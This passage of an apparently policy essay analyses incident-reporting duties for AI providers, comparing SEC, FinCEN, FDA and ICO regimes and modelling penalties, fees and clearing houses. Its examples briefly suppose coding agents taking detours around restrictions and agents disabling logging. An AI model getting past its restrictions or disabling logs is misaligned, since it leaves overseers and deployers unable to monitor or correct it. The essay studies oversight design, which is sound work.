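American listed companies are a clearer case of firms reporting early to protect themselves. The four-day rule, which took effect for most of them in December 2023, applies only once a company has decided that an incident is material. The company then files under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, a form for urgent news to investors. In the first five months, many of the companies that filed said they had not yet decided whether the incident was material, according to Paul, Weiss' *SEC Staff Clarifies Form 8-K Reporting Requirements for Cyber Incidents*. Some seem to have worried that the regulator would fault them for filing late, as Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Clarifies Confusion Concerning Cybersecurity Incident Reporting* explains.

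In May 2024 Erik Gerding, a director at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), asked companies to keep Item 1.05 of Form 8-K for material incidents. They could voluntarily disclose other incidents under Item 8.01. If companies put everything under Item 1.05, investors might mistake minor incidents for material ones, or material ones for minor, according to NYU's *SEC Staff Provides Guidance on Cyber Form 8-K Reporting*. A company that reported an incident under Item 8.01 and later found it material would have to file again under Item 1.05.

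Gerding did not want to discourage voluntary disclosure, because news of an incident can still be useful to investors when the incident is minor or its significance is undecided. The problem was that the early filings all carried the same label. AI providers could avoid this problem by marking each notice as a required warning or optional information, so that a web studio could read only the required warnings.

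### Too few notices and too many

The argument against worrying about over-reporting in AI is that hardly anyone is reporting incidents. The best-known incidents of 2026 did not come to light through mandatory reports. OpenAI initially published six reports under its voluntary framework, few enough for a deployer to read in an afternoon.

This is a good reason to introduce a duty but weak evidence about what AI providers would do under one, because without a duty they have had no reason to send notices defensively. Banks had been filing suspicious activity reports for about nine years when FinCEN made its complaint, whereas British organisations were over-reporting within months.

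Banks also differ from AI providers in whom they report on. A bank reports on its customers, and a false report mainly harms the customer, as in the widely publicised false report about Bob Dole, a former Senate majority leader. Takáts therefore treats banks as honest informants whose information needs protecting from excessive fines. An AI provider reports on itself, so it has little to lose by disclosing a trivial oddity but a great deal to lose by disclosing a serious fault.

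The same penalty can therefore produce too many trivial notices and too few serious ones. Suppose the penalty for silence is $20 million and a concealed incident has a 10% chance of being discovered. The provider sees an oddity that has a 1% chance of proving important. The expected penalty for ignoring it is $20,000, so the provider spends $10,000 on a notice, even though the payments firm would be better off without it. The provider then discovers the coding agent's detours. It conceals them, because disclosure would cost $10 million and concealment would cost $3 million on average.

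Raising the penalty solves only one of the two problems. At $90 million, the provider would have reason to disclose the detours, but it would also send a notice about any oddity with more than a 0.1% chance of mattering. Raising the chance of discovery would help more. If audits raised it to 50%, a penalty of $10 million would be enough to make the provider disclose the detours. But the provider would still send a notice about anything with more than a 0.2% chance of mattering, so it would also need a reason not to send useless notices.

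How useful notices are also depends on who receives them. The same 412 notices could help an agency looking for patterns but be a nuisance to a two-person web studio.

### Remedies

Regulators have already tried several ways of making reports more useful, with mixed or unclear results.

| Remedy | Closest attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower duty | FDA's 2010 rule | Reports per drug seem to have risen slightly |
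| Separate label for lesser incidents | SEC's 2024 guidance | Unclear |
| Clearing house | FinCEN | Banks' reports kept increasing |
| Advice before reporting | ICO's phone line | About a third of callers decided not to report |
| Standard electronic reports | FDA | Successful pilot, but effect on usefulness unclear |
| Published measure of usefulness | FDA's audit of 160 reports | Complaints continued in 2022 |
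| Fee for each report | None of these regimes | Untested |

#### Narrow notices and a broad clearing house

The most promising arrangement for AI is a narrow duty to notify deployers alongside a broad, confidential reporting channel to a clearing house. Providers would tell deployers about listed events in the model versions they use. They would send near misses, test results and weak suspicions to the clearing house, which would compare them across providers. If three providers independently reported that their agents had started to disable logging, the clearing house could warn all three providers' deployers, even if each provider had dismissed its own case.

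Banking already has clearing houses for reports. Italian banks report to a financial intelligence unit that stands between them and the courts, as dalla Pellegrina et al. describe, and FinCEN forwards American banks' reports to investigators. FinCEN's experience suggests that a clearing house only shifts the excess reports elsewhere unless it has enough staff to sort them. An AI clearing house would start with an easier task, because ten developers sending 412 reports each would produce 4,120 a year, less than a quarter of what the FDA's cancer office received.

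Confidentiality would make it easier for providers to be frank, but they could also use it to hide incidents from deployers. Telling the clearing house should therefore not satisfy a provider's duty to notify the payments firm. The clearing house would also need a duty to pass on anything that met the threshold for notifying deployers, without naming the customers involved.

The narrow duty would have to be easier to apply than the FDA's. American banks must also report every cash transaction above $10,000, whether or not it looks suspicious. An inspector can check afterwards whether a bank has done so, and the bank gains nothing by reporting smaller sums. But people can work around such a precise rule. Criminals split large deposits into several small ones, and a provider could call its agent's restrictions "preferences" so that getting past one would not count as a reportable incident.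 A law could prevent this by basing the test on what the provider told customers the restriction would do.

#### Standard notices and automated sorting

If notices came in a standard format that software can process, the payments firm's system could show its engineers only those that matched its own versions and permissions. A filter that removed 90% of the irrelevant notices and, by mistake, 5% of the important ones would cut the defensive provider's 412 notices to about 58, of which 19 would matter. The engineers would see one more useful notice than the careful provider sent, and would have less to read.

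The FDA has planned electronic reports partly to make uninformative ones easier to identify. Sorting AI incident reports would depend heavily on what providers put in the form. A defensive provider might mark every fault as "potentially severe", which would defeat a filter based on severity. Versions, permissions and the number of times staff have seen the behaviour are harder to exaggerate, because an auditor can compare them with the provider's records.

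A deployer could also have a language model read the notices, though preferably not the model the notices are about. This would help with poorly written notices but could not supply facts the provider left out.

#### Publishing how useful the notices were

Deployers could mark each notice as useful or not, and the clearing house could publish the share marked useful for each provider. A business choosing between two coding agents would know which provider was likely to send notices that waste its engineers' time. The FDA measured usefulness in a single audit and didn't publish a rate for each company, so the audit put little pressure on any company.

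Publishing only a usefulness rate would encourage providers to send too few notices. A provider that sent one notice a year, about the most obvious fault, would score 100%. The clearing house would therefore also have to publish each provider's coverage, the share of important events it sent notices about. In the example, the careful provider would score 27% for usefulness and 90% for coverage, the defensive one 5% and 100%, and the nearly silent one 100% and 5%. Coverage is much harder to measure because auditors would have to find the important events that a provider did not disclose.

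#### Charging for padding

Takáts's reporting fee would make a provider consider what its notices cost deployers. A useless notice to 3,000 deployers costs the provider $10,000 but could cost the deployers $3 million if each spent $1,000 on it. With the $90 million penalty, a fee of $350,000 per notice would raise the provider's threshold from 0.1% to the 4% that suits the payments firm. The fee would hardly affect the decision about the coding agent, because it would add only 3.5% to the $10 million cost of disclosure. The government could return the money to the industry, as Takáts suggests, without removing the incentive.

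A flat fee would be risky because it would fall most heavily on small providers and charge careful ones for honest false alarms, which make up most of the notices from a sensible warning system. It seems better to penalise only padding that an auditor can prove, such as leaving out the affected version when the provider knew it, or splitting one fault into several notices.

Takáts also proposes a safe harbour that would spare banks that report well from fines for some time. It would cover a firm's decisions not to report, rather than protect the firm from the consequences of what it discloses. An AI provider could qualify by recording why it dismissed each event and letting an auditor check a sample. It could then leave out the 345 extra notices without risking a $20 million penalty if two of those events later proved important. The protection should not cover events that the provider's own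 staff had recognised as serious.
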